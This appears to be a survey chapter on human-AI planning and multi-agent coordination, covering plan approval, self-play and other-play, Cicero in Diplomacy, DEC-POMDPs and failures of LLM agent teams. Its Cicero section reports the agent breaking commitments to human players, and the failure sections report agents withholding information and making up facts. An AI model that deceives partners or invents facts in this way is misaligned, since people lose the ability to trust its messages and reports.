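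Taking part in planning did not improve participants' calibration, and neither did approving the actions one by one. He, Demartini and Gadiraju think this was probably because the flawed plans looked plausible. Taking part did improve results, because participants could repair imperfect plans and correct errors during execution. But it also took a lot of mental effort and lowered their confidence in their decisions, and on some tasks their edits made the plan worse.

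Participants could therefore fix some of the mistakes without becoming better at telling good plans from bad ones. This makes sense if people fix the mistakes they notice but remain just as confident when they overlook one. Today's models write much better plans than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to notice. We cannot tell from the experiment which of these effects is larger.

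Designers can make better use of people's attention. He, Kim and colleagues suggest that the system highlight what an edit changed and warn about steps whose inputs don't match or whose results nobody uses. A program can find such faults without getting tired, but it can't detect that the host has left a guest off the list. Her time is therefore better spent on facts only she knows.

### Seeing the consequences first

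A step that looks correct may have consequences that the plan doesn't show. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes letting people explore simulated outcomes before they approve anything. An assistant that plans by searching already compares many possible futures, but the person usually sees only the path it recommends.

For example, an assistant might recommend a cheap connecting flight with a one-hour layover. A simulation would show that this connection has a 30 per cent risk of delay, that a later flight avoids the risk for 50 dollars more, and that another option lands at a different airport. The traveller can then weigh the risk herself. If a delay would cost her more than about 167 dollars (50 divided by 0.3), the later flight is the better choice. Seeing the alternatives might also remind her that she has a friend near the other airport.

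He and Lim discuss three choices for designers: how far ahead to simulate, how many futures to show and in how much detail. Each involves a trade-off. If a simulation predicts each step correctly 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it predicts all ten steps of a ten-step future correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. Showing more futures gives the person more to compare, but she may already be tired of reading plans.

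The proposal comes from a perspective paper with no experiment. He and Lim acknowledge that language models asked to simulate the future may invent details or be too optimistic. The simulation may also share the plan's errors. If the assistant doesn't know that the hall has steps, every future it shows the host will have all forty guests in their seats, including any who can't climb them. Simulation is therefore most useful for risks that the assistant knows about and the person has overlooked, such as the short layover. The person still has to read the plan to catch errors caused by facts the assistant lacks.

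### What approval covers

When the host presses "accept", she permits the assistant to carry out the steps she has seen. If those steps included booking the station room, the assistant was authorized to book it. But joint plans are normally partial, and her approval doesn't settle what the plan leaves open, such as whether the assistant may agree to a cancellation fee of 400 euros. Magentic-UI therefore asks for approval before high-stakes actions even after the person has accepted the plan.

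Approval also gives some evidence that the plan is sound, but how much depends on how carefully the host read it. GPT-4o-mini wrote faulty plans 14 per cent of the time on the AMBIPOM questions. At that rate, if the host approves every sound plan and catches 80 per cent of the faulty ones, about 3 per cent of the plans she approves will be faulty. If she is tired and catches only 20 per cent, the figure is 11.5 per cent, so her approval adds little evidence, although the system's log looks the same.

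A sound plan can still go wrong when the assistant carries it out. In the Plan-Then-Execute experiment, the assistant turned each main step into exactly one action. If a step needed two actions, such as "book the room and order lunch", the assistant could drop one, even though the person had approved a plan that included both.

Finally, a plan can follow a request exactly and still be wrong, because the request may misstate the goal. In one task from the same experiment, the request is for a flight to Amsterdam tomorrow, but it also mentions an important meeting next Wednesday. A plan for tomorrow's flight counted as correct. Unless tomorrow is Wednesday, a good colleague would ask about the date before presenting a plan for approval.

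## Coordinating with an unfamiliar partner

A written plan leaves small details open. The host and the assistant may agree that the assistant will book the caterer without discussing where to record the booking. People who have worked together settle such details by convention, a habit that works because both share it. An assistant that has never worked with this host must guess her conventions or learn them quickly.

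### What self-play teaches

Developers have trained many strong game-playing programs by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why this works better for competition than for cooperation. If one player's gain is the other's loss, an agent that has prepared for a perfect opponent only benefits from a human's mistake, but if the players share the reward, the mistake hurts both. In the paper's example, an agent expects a reward of 8 because a perfect partner would choose the best branch of the game, but the person chooses another and both get 1.

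A person who makes no mistakes can still have different conventions from their partner's. Suppose the host and the assistant each use either the shared calendar or the shared spreadsheet for a booking. They earn 1 if they choose the same place and 0 if they don't.

| | Assistant uses calendar | Assistant uses spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| Host uses calendar | 1 | 0 |
| Host uses spreadsheet | 0 | 1 |

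If an agent and its copy each choose the calendar with probability *p*, their expected reward is p² + (1 − p)². This is lowest, at 0.5, when *p* is one half, and rises to 1 as *p* approaches either 0 or 1. Training therefore magnifies whatever small preference the agent starts with. Half the training runs will produce an agent that always chooses the calendar, and half will produce one that always chooses the spreadsheet. Each agent scores 1 with its own copy, but two agents from separate runs score only 0.5 on average.

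Suppose that eight in ten hosts always use the calendar and the rest always use the spreadsheet. Over ten bookings, an agent that learned the calendar convention will match the host eight times on average, and one that learned the spreadsheet convention will match twice. Developers can't tell from self-play which of the two agents they have.

In larger games the conventions can be much stranger. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colour and number. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, a convention no human would immediately understand.

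### Training with a model of people

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* to test a remedy. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, and both earn 20 points per soup. In some of the game's five kitchens the cooks easily get in each other's way, and in one neither can make a soup alone.

They recorded between 12 and 17 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They trained a network on half of the data to copy what people did in each situation, a technique called behaviour cloning. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with this clone as its partner, and kept a second clone, trained on the other half, for testing. The agent thus learned a best response to a fixed human model, as in the simpler kind of assistance game.

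Sixty people recruited online played in all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the two types trained without human data in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of them in the other two. The self-play agents did not adapt to their partners. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they kept walking in one direction and colliding with the person until the person gave way.

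The advantage was smaller with real people than with the test clone. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents, which a clone cannot do. They also note that cloned players behave more randomly than trained agents, so practising with one may have prepared the agent for more situations, whether or not the clone resembled a person. They considered this an unlikely explanation for their result, but the next study made it more plausible.

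### Training with many different partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used no human data to train their agent. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages:

1. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting weights, and saved three versions of each: the untrained one, one that earned half the final reward, and the finished one.
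2. They froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent to do as well as possible with partners drawn from this pool.

The different starting weights produce different conventions, and the earlier versions stand in for less skilled partners. Because the partners no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them.

In the test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents. Teams with the co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with any other type, including an agent trained with a cloned human, and participants preferred it as a partner. Training with unskilled partners was essential. When Strouse and colleagues used only finished agents as training partners, deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a cloned human and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner acting at random.

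Human data may still be useful despite this result. The cloned humans in this comparison came from only five recorded games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues used. In the booking example, the two methods have different strengths. A clone of the average host picks the calendar 80 per cent of the time, so an agent trained with it always uses the calendar. It matches eight bookings out of ten on average, but none with a host who uses the spreadsheet. An agent trained with both kinds of host learns to check where the first booking went and use the same tool for the rest. It matches the first booking half the time and the other nine every time, for an average of 9.5. If it also knew that most hosts use the calendar, it would average 9.8. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining varied partners with human-like ones.

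Training with a pool of partners that all want the same thing also leaves an agent unprepared for people who want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a cook who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. The co-play agent added onions to the same pot, which produced worthless mixed soups. None of its training partners had preferred tomatoes, since onion soup earned the most. The proposed remedy is to add partners with other preferences to the pool, including ones that score badly.

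It is hard to know when a pool is varied enough. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested CoMeDi, which trains agents on deliberately different conventions, with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only method that scored higher on average with the participants than an expert human partner did. Yet only 2,349 of 5,000 situations from those games fitted one of the trained conventions with a probability above 50 per cent. People may have mixed several conventions or used others outside the pool.

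### Avoiding arbitrary choices

Another approach is to train agents not to rely on arbitrary conventions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, study zero-shot coordination, in which partners who trained separately must work together without practice. They start with a game with ten levers, in which two strangers earn 1 point if they pull the same one. The strangers can only guess, so they match a tenth of the time. But if one lever is worth 0.9 instead of 1, both should pull it, because it is the only lever they can tell apart from the others and guessing among the other nine would earn 0.11 on average. Agents trained by self-play never learn to do this, because an agent and its copy can agree on a lever worth 1.

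Other-play finds it by changing what the agent practises with. Let Φ be the set of symmetries of the game, meaning all the ways of relabelling it that leave it essentially unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both pay 1. Self-play looks for the policies with the highest joint return J(π¹, π²). Other-play relabels the partner's policy at random and looks for the highest average:

π\* = argmax E_{φ∼Φ} [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

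A convention that depends on the labels fails when they change, so training removes it. In the booking game, the calendar and the spreadsheet are interchangeable, so no policy can match the first booking more than half the time. If the partners could also telephone each other, which takes longer and earns a reward of 0.9, partners trained with other-play would choose the telephone.

The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled them during training. The table gives average scores out of 25 for twelve agents trained with each method, playing first with copies of themselves and then with one another. The extra task is predicting whether a card is playable.

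| Training method | With a copy | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 shuffled decks, tied on two and did worse on three. Hu and colleagues call the results preliminary. An earlier agent, programmed by hand to play well with people, had averaged about 15.

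The self-play agent in this test had scored 20.99 with separately trained versions of itself, close to the other-play agents' 22.07. So agents can coordinate well with others of their kind and still confuse a person. Shuffling colours also doesn't remove all private conventions. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works the same way however the colours are shuffled.

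Developers must also supply the symmetries, which Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out are computationally hard to find. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, they instead train a series of agents, each learning to respond to the one at the level below. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training all the levels at the same time.

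Finally, other-play ignores names, which people rely on to coordinate. People asked to meet a friend in New York without agreeing on a place pick somewhere famous. Similarly, a host may look in the calendar because that is where events go, and an assistant that treats the two places as interchangeable misses this clue.

### Cicero and partners with their own aims

In all these games, both players want the same result, but in the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territories called supply centres. Each runs a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Players need allies to do well, but only one can win, so alliances eventually break. An agent has to predict how people will behave, and an agent trained only through self-play does this poorly.

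Imitating people is not enough, because cloned players tend to be weaker than the people they copy. The method piKL combines imitation with planning, and Laidlaw and colleagues later used it to simulate the builders who trained AssistanceZero. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) gives the quantity that each player maximises:

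ũ(π) = u(π) − λ · D_KL(π ‖ τ)

Here *u* is the expected reward given the other players' policies, τ is a policy trained to imitate people, and D_KL measures how far π departs from τ. The parameter λ sets the penalty for departing. If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy is:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(u(a) / λ)

This resembles the Boltzmann rule, with 1/λ in place of β and human habits as the starting point. Suppose people choose a move worth 0.9 95 per cent of the time and a move worth 1 the other 5 per cent. The agent then picks the better move 12.5 per cent of the time with λ = 0.1 and 99.9 per cent of the time with λ = 0.01.

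*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) tested piKL on 226 human games of Diplomacy without messages. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted people's moves as accurately as pure imitation did and scored much higher in play. With λ = 0.001, it played better and predicted people's moves more accurately than planning with no penalty.

Meta's Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues present in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), also converses with the other players. It predicts each player's moves from the board and the messages so far, and chooses its own moves with piKL. A language model then writes messages that fit Cicero's planned moves. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who played more than one game.

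These results do not separate negotiating skill from good tactics. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two. They first ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven could send messages. The most useful kind of message was worth an estimated 0.2 extra supply centres (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8. This suggests that Cicero gains little from messaging copies of itself, but in a human league the other players might soon ally against someone who sent no messages.

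Cicero also played 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of itself in the remaining seats. It won 20 of them. Since Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good, so its advantage is real but smaller than it first appears.

To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded every player's planned moves before the players talked. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the other player made the suggested move and had not already planned it. People's suggestions to one another succeeded 21.1 per cent of the time, and Cicero's suggestions to people 10.9 per cent.

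People also trusted Cicero less than its conduct seemed to justify. They thought 14.4 per cent of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of other people's. Yet by an automatic count, Cicero broke a commitment to a person in 0.76 per cent of its messages, while people broke commitments in 1.2 per cent of their messages to Cicero and 1.5 per cent of their messages to one another. These rates are rough because about half of the flagged breaches were false alarms. The participants knew that some players were bots, which may have made them suspicious, and they had usually identified Cicero by the end.

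Cicero's success therefore seems to have come more from tactics than from diplomacy. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop it, gives its use of language more credit. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), he observed that Cicero learned to exploit features of the communication phase. He also describes Diplodocus, a related agent for games without messages, which played Germany mainly as a naval power, although people traditionally rely on its armies. Zijlstra adopted some of Diplodocus's ideas in his own play, so conventions can also pass from agents to people.

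### Language models with different kinds of players

Language models learn human conventions from human writing, and they can ask about details such as where to record a booking. Recent work has therefore moved towards adapting to a particular partner. *CooT* (2025), for example, trains a model to learn how to coordinate from what happens during the game. In its study, each participant plays with seven different agents in each of three *Overcooked* kitchens.

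*CollabBench* (2026) tests language models with partners of varied temperament. Its designers had several language models play partners with different levels of the Big Five personality traits, such as openness. They grouped the partners' behaviour into profiles and kept those whose reasoning and actions matched the described personality. An anxious player, for example, may hesitate and send many messages. The tests use a household task, in which two partners find and collect objects, and a version of *Overcooked* in which players can send messages. With the varied partners, the household task took 9.3 per cent more steps and the *Overcooked* score was 23.1 per cent lower than with standard partners.

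The designers then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with these players. They rewarded it for finishing the task well and, at each step, for sending messages and for scoring well with a judge model that had the partner's profile. The table averages the results over the two roles the model could take. The judge's scores are for the household task.

| Model | Household task, steps | Kitchen score | Helpfulness | Empathy |
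|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 87.3 | 86.4 | 1.13 | 2.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 67.6 | 100.8 | 1.44 | 3.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 136.2 | 2.69 | 3.20 |

Training brought the small model close to GPT-5.2 in empathy but left it far behind in helpfulness. When trained without rewards for communication, the model also became faster, but it gradually stopped communicating and played as if it were alone.

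The simulated partners were only slightly unfamiliar, because the training profiles for the household task were slightly altered versions of the test profiles, and all five test kitchens had also appeared in training. The same language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, played the partners and scored the empathy. A small study with 15 real people supports part of the result. Participants finished in fewer steps with either trained version than with the original model, and rated the fully trained one highest. They described the version without the extra rewards as efficient but cold.

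### What collaborators believe about each other

A partner's actions do not always reveal whether she thinks the two of them understand each other. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans' ALMANAC*, collected data on this from 25 pairs of people doing the Map Task. One person, the Guide, has a map with a route on it. The other, the Follower, has a map with only the landmarks and must draw the route from the Guide's written messages. Participants reported their thoughts aloud at three points during the task. Afterwards they labelled all 2,987 of their actions with what they had thought the team's goal was, what they had thought their partner intended, and why they had acted.

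In 13 of the pairs, the Guide could watch the Follower's drawing. Averaged over sessions, participants in these pairs labelled their partner's intent as "understood and aligned" for about 67 per cent of actions, compared with 52 per cent in the other pairs. But their routes were no more accurate, scoring 0.65 out of 1 against 0.67. With so few pairs, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the shared view may have made partners feel better understood without making their routes more accurate. That is a reason to be cautious about judging an assistant by how well its user thinks they get along.

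Chen and colleagues then asked language models to predict each participant's next action and next set of labels. Giving the models the participant's own labels improved their predictions of actions only slightly. GPT-5.5 predicted the type of a Follower's next action with an accuracy of 0.56 to 0.59 without the labels and 0.58 to 0.61 with them.

Guides' labels were much harder to predict than Followers' labels. The four general-purpose models correctly identified what Followers thought their partner intended 67 to 76 per cent of the time, but only 34 to 58 per cent of the time for Guides. Always answering "understood and aligned" would have been right about 65 per cent of the time across both roles. Reasons for acting were even harder to predict, with 23 to 32 per cent accuracy for Guides. Qwen3-4B, a small model trained on the data, reached 84 per cent on what Followers thought their partner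 intended, but did no better than the other models on Guides.

In the workshop, the host is more like the Guide, because she knows where the plan should lead and watches the assistant try to get there. She gives directions in her messages but leaves out much of her reasoning, so an assistant may find it hard to tell from them whether she thinks they are still following the same plan.

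## Planning across many agents

Suppose the host's assistant now shares the work with two other agents. The assistant handles the venue, a catering agent deals with the caterer, and a travel agent books the speakers' trains. All three are working on the same workshop, but each has only part of the information. The travel agent has the arrival time of the main speaker's train (12.40), and the catering agent has the time when the caterer must serve lunch (12.15). Unless one tells the other, the speaker will miss lunch.

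### Why the problem grows so fast

The decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or DEC-POMDP, describes problems of this kind. It extends the POMDP to *m* agents and consists of:

- a set of states *s*, which no agent needs to see in full;
- a set of actions aⁱ and a set of observations oⁱ for each agent *i*;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a¹, …, aᵐ), which depends on everyone's actions;
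- an observation function O(o¹, …, oᵐ | a¹, …, aᵐ, s′);
- one reward R(s, a¹, …, aᵐ), which all the agents share;
- a fixed number of steps.

Each agent follows a local policy πⁱ, which chooses an action using only what that agent has observed so far. Solving the DEC-POMDP means finding the combination of local policies with the highest expected total reward. A single planner can compute all the policies in advance, but each agent must then act without seeing the others' observations.

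Suppose each agent has two actions, such as booking or waiting, and gets one of two observations after each step. It has seen nothing when it chooses its first action. By the second step it may have seen either of two observations, by the third any of four sequences, and by the fourth any of eight. A four-step policy must therefore choose one of two actions in each of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 situations, so there are 2¹⁵ possible policies for one agent. Each additional agent multiplies the number of joint policies by 2¹⁵.

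| Steps | One agent | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 128 | 16,384 | about 2.1 million |
| 4 | 32,768 | about 1.07 billion | about 35 trillion |
| 5 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | about 9.9 × 10²⁷ |

The difficulty comes from the agents' separate information as well as from the number of policies. If two agents could see each other's observations immediately, a single planner could control both. Over four steps it would have about 1.5 × 10⁵¹ policies to choose from, far more than the 1.07 billion in the table, but its problem would be easier because it could summarise the past in one belief and choose the best action for each belief separately. Agents with separate information cannot do this. The catering agent's best action depends on what the travel agent will do, which depends on emails the catering agent has not seen. Changing one entry in one agent's policy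 can therefore change the best choice for many entries in the other's.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman made this difference precise in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (journal version 2002). A computer can solve an ordinary MDP in polynomial time. Solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, and the known exact methods take exponential time. Solving a DEC-POMDP with two or more agents is complete for NEXP, the class of problems that a nondeterministic computer can solve in exponential time. This proves that no method can solve every DEC-POMDP in polynomial time. Computer scientists suspect the same of POMDPs but haven't proved it. In the worst case, solving a DEC-POMDP probably takes doubly exponential time.

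The proof uses a puzzle about covering a square grid with tiles that must match their neighbours. Each of two agents learns the position of one square and names a tile for it, without knowing the other agent's square. To be sure their answers never conflict, the agents must agree beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole grid. The agents learn the positions one binary digit at a time, so a game of about 40 steps can require a tiling of more than a million squares.

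The result covers the worst case, and many real tasks are much easier. If lunch and the trains affected each other only through the arrival time, one message would remove most of the problem.

### Agents that reason about each other's reasoning

Agents without agreed policies also have to guess what the others will do. The catering agent could ask for a later lunch, or the travel agent could look for an earlier train. If both do so, the speaker arrives early and waits. If each expects the other to change its booking, neither does. Reasoning one step further doesn't solve the problem, because the other agent may be doing the same, and there is no natural place to stop.

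Designers usually stop after a step or two. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) built an agent that keeps its own beliefs separate from its estimate of another agent's beliefs. It predicts what the other agent would do given those estimated beliefs, considers its own replies, works out what each agent would then observe, and repeats this for the next time step. It drops unlikely branches to keep the search manageable.

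The test used a three-by-three grid, where two agents had to swap corners and got stuck if they entered the same cell. Two ordinary agents both headed for the centre and got stuck. When one agent could reason about the other, it expected the other to take the centre and went round. If both had reasoned this way, each might have left the centre free for the other and met it on the way round. Each agent had nine actions, so without pruning, a three-step plan would allow 81³, or 531,441, sequences of joint actions.

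Pöppel, Kahl and Kopp (2021), in *Resonating Minds*, argue that full reasoning of this kind is too slow for real-time coordination. Each of their agents instead adjusts its own intention directly in response to its estimate of its partner's intention, by an amount the designer sets. In cooking tasks based on *Overcooked*, pairs of these agents did about as well as methods that need more computation. However, agents using this shortcut cannot deliberately divide complementary work between them, as a workshop requires.

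### Inferring who is doing what

Bayesian Delegation, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) present in *Too many cooks*, lets agents divide the work without talking. Each agent infers which subtask everyone is working on and chooses its own to fit:

1. It lists every possible division of labour *d*, including those in which several agents share a subtask.
2. It gives each division a starting probability. Divisions with a subtask that nobody can start yet get zero, and those that the agents could finish sooner get more.
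3. It watches what everyone does and updates these probabilities by inverse planning.
4. It takes the most probable division and works on the subtask that this division gives it.
5. It plans its next move. If the others are on different subtasks, it predicts their movements and avoids getting in their way. If another agent shares its subtask, it plans for both of them and carries out its own part.

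If *H* is the history so far and d(i) is the subtask that *d* gives to agent *i*, the update in step 3 is:

P(d | H) ∝ P(d) · Πₜ Πᵢ P(aₜⁱ | sₜ, d(i))

Each factor comes from the Boltzmann rule, so actions that advance a subtask more are more probable for an agent working on it.

Suppose two agents, A and B, have to send invitations and order lunch, and each of the four possible divisions of the work starts with probability 0.25. A opens the guest list. It would do this with probability 0.8 if it were sending invitations and 0.4 if it were ordering lunch, because the caterer needs a headcount. B opens the caterer's page, which it would do with probability 0.7 if it were ordering lunch and 0.1 if it were sending invitations.

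| Division of labour | Likelihood | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| A invitations, B lunch | 0.56 | 0.583 |
| Both lunch | 0.28 | 0.292 |
| Both invitations | 0.08 | 0.083 |
| A lunch, B invitations | 0.04 | 0.042 |

Both agents now settle on the first division. Unlike in CLIPS, each agent also counts its own actions as evidence, because the agents already know the goal and only need to agree on who does what. Their beliefs move closer together when each agent judges everyone's actions as an outside observer would.

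Wang and colleagues tested the method with three recipes in each of three kitchens and compared it with four simpler kinds of agent. The table gives the average number of steps a team needed, up to a limit of 100.

| Agents | Two cooks | Three cooks |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Same starting beliefs, never updated | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Equal starting beliefs, updated | 50.4 | 56.8 |
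| Never share a subtask | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Ignore what the others are doing | 71.1 | 75.9 |

With two cooks, good starting beliefs accounted for most of the advantage, and watching the partner saved only about two more steps. With three cooks, watching the partners saved about seven. But adding the third cook brought almost no benefit. The best team finished less than one step sooner than with two, and most of the other teams became slower.

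In a separate experiment, 45 people watched six scenes of two cooks and judged which subtask each cook was working on. Bayesian Delegation matched their average judgements more closely than any of the other four methods did, although it was not trained on human data.

These kitchens are easier than a general DEC-POMDP because every cook sees the whole room and only the other cooks' intentions are hidden. The catering agent cannot see the train times either. The number of ways to divide subtasks among agents grows quickly, from four with two agents and two subtasks to nearly 9.8 million with ten agents and five subtasks. Wang and colleagues expect larger groups to need hierarchies, norms and conventions.

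### Treating the group as one planner

When two cooks share a subtask, each imagines one planner controlling both of them, works out what the two should do together, and then does its share. This avoids nested reasoning about what the other cook expects it to do. The drawback is a larger set of actions, with 25 combinations for two cooks who each have five moves and 125 for three.

The cooks may also work out different plans. If passing the lettuce to the left is as good as passing it to the right, each may prepare for a different side, which is the problem of zero-shot coordination again.

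An orchestrator removes this ambiguity by making one plan and assigning the parts. The host's assistant could tell the catering agent to move lunch to one o'clock and the travel agent not to change the train, so neither has to guess what the other is doing. Ten agents that all talk to one another need 45 links, but only ten if each talks only to an orchestrator. With three agents, an orchestrator doesn't reduce the number of links, because both arrangements need three.

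If agents could report everything they knew instantly and without overhead, their planning problem would be an ordinary POMDP. In practice, they send summaries. The travel agent may report "train booked" and leave out the arrival time because nothing in its instructions made the time seem important. The orchestrator then makes a consistent plan from incomplete facts. Everyone also has to wait while the orchestrator reads the reports, and if it has misunderstood the host, it passes that mistake on to the whole team.

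### When a team does better than one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured when these savings outweigh the drawbacks. They tested 260 combinations of language model, benchmark and team structure, using nine models that ranged up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared four kinds of team with a single agent, which got extra rounds of reasoning to compensate for having no teammates. In the first kind, an orchestrator directed the work. In the second, the agents worked independently and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In the third, peers debated, and the fourth combined an orchestrator with some debate.

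The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change with a team. For example, a change of +80.8 per cent on the finance tasks means a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent.

| Tasks | Single agent | With an orchestrator | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
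| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Across all tasks and team structures, the average change was −0.3 per cent, but some gains and losses were very large. Financial analysis divides naturally, because one agent can read the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations. Making a wall in Minecraft takes three quick steps in a fixed order. In that task, the orchestrator assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, which left less of the budget for crafting. In planning the workshop, comparing caterers, hotels and printers resembles the finance tasks, while choosing a date, then a venue, then a lunch that the venue allows resembles the crafting.

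Kim and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb that extra agents tend to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The figure is rough because it depends on an estimated effect of team size that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rule also fails on the command-line tasks, where the single agent succeeded well under 45 per cent of the time and the orchestrator still reduced performance.

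The full statistical model picked the best structure for 87 per cent of the combinations held out for testing, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice. It predicted the scores themselves much less well, explaining about 37 per cent of the variation. A simpler version that used only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36 per cent, so detailed measurements of how the teams communicated added very little.

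The paper also reports that independent teams "amplify" errors 17.2 times and orchestrated teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in failed tasks. Teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. An orchestrated team also used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

Several 2026 studies find that adding agents stops helping at small team sizes. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams built from one model correctly answered 31 of 51 algebra questions with two agents (60.78 per cent), 37 with four (72.55 per cent) and 33 with eight (64.71 per cent). The fall from four agents to eight is only four questions, but a similar rise and fall in a different kind of team makes the pattern more believable. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026)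 found that teams building software applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. Token use doesn't show whether eight agents built better software than four.

### How teams of agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 recorded runs of seven systems and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor design of the system or its instructions, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The systems failed between 41 and 86.7 per cent of the time. They used older models, but some failures came from how the work was organised, since changing one system's workflow raised its success rate by 9.4 per cent.

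*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) includes a breakdown that appears to repeat these figures. Misalignment between agents makes up 32.3 per cent of failures. This includes failing to ask for clarification, at 6.8 per cent of all failures, and withholding information, at only 0.8 per cent. In the paper's own runs, the failures that best distinguished unsuccessful attempts from successful ones were those in which an agent checked a wrong result and accepted it.

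Many of these failures could come from weak models rather than poor coordination. To separate the two, *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested pairs of agents on problems that either agent could solve alone when given all the information, but divided that information between them. The pairs still did worse than the better of the two agents working alone. They had trouble establishing what they were both talking about, asking for information, combining it, and deriving the answer again from what they had gathered. Some pairs made up facts that neither agent had stated.

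Coordination also depends on whether agents must act at the same time. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested teams in a simulated world, where they scored about 6 per cent of the possible total at every level of difficulty. They did better when one agent prepared something and another finished it within a certain time than when both had to act at once. This fits Friedenberg and Halpern's result that partners need full common belief only for simultaneous action. The catering and travel agents can mostly leave results for each other, so they avoid the harder task of acting simultaneously.

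Discussion does not reliably correct mistakes either. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that had to estimate a probability. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the final estimate was given with unjustified confidence. In another team, agents criticised one another's answers until the one agent with the correct minority view abandoned it. These individual cases show that such failures happen, but not how often.

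### Shared memory and approval steps

In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) tested whether better organisation could prevent such losses in teams that include people. They ran 1,482 sessions on 38 archaeology questions, such as which century copper first peaked in. Each session had one AI agent and up to two simulated people. They instructed one simulated person to focus on the data, and the other to focus on the meaning of the question and the strength of the evidence.

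Some teams started by building a shared memory that recorded who knew what, who was responsible for what and what evidence a good answer needed. Some teams had approval steps, so certain actions took effect only after a particular participant had agreed. In teams with both, members used the shared memory to decide which actions needed approval and from whom. In teams with approval steps alone, Kotalwar and colleagues assigned the approvers.

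The agent working alone scored 0.71 out of 1. The table gives the teams' scores.

| Organisation | Agent and data analyst | Agent and researcher | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added structure | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Shared memory | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Approval steps | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

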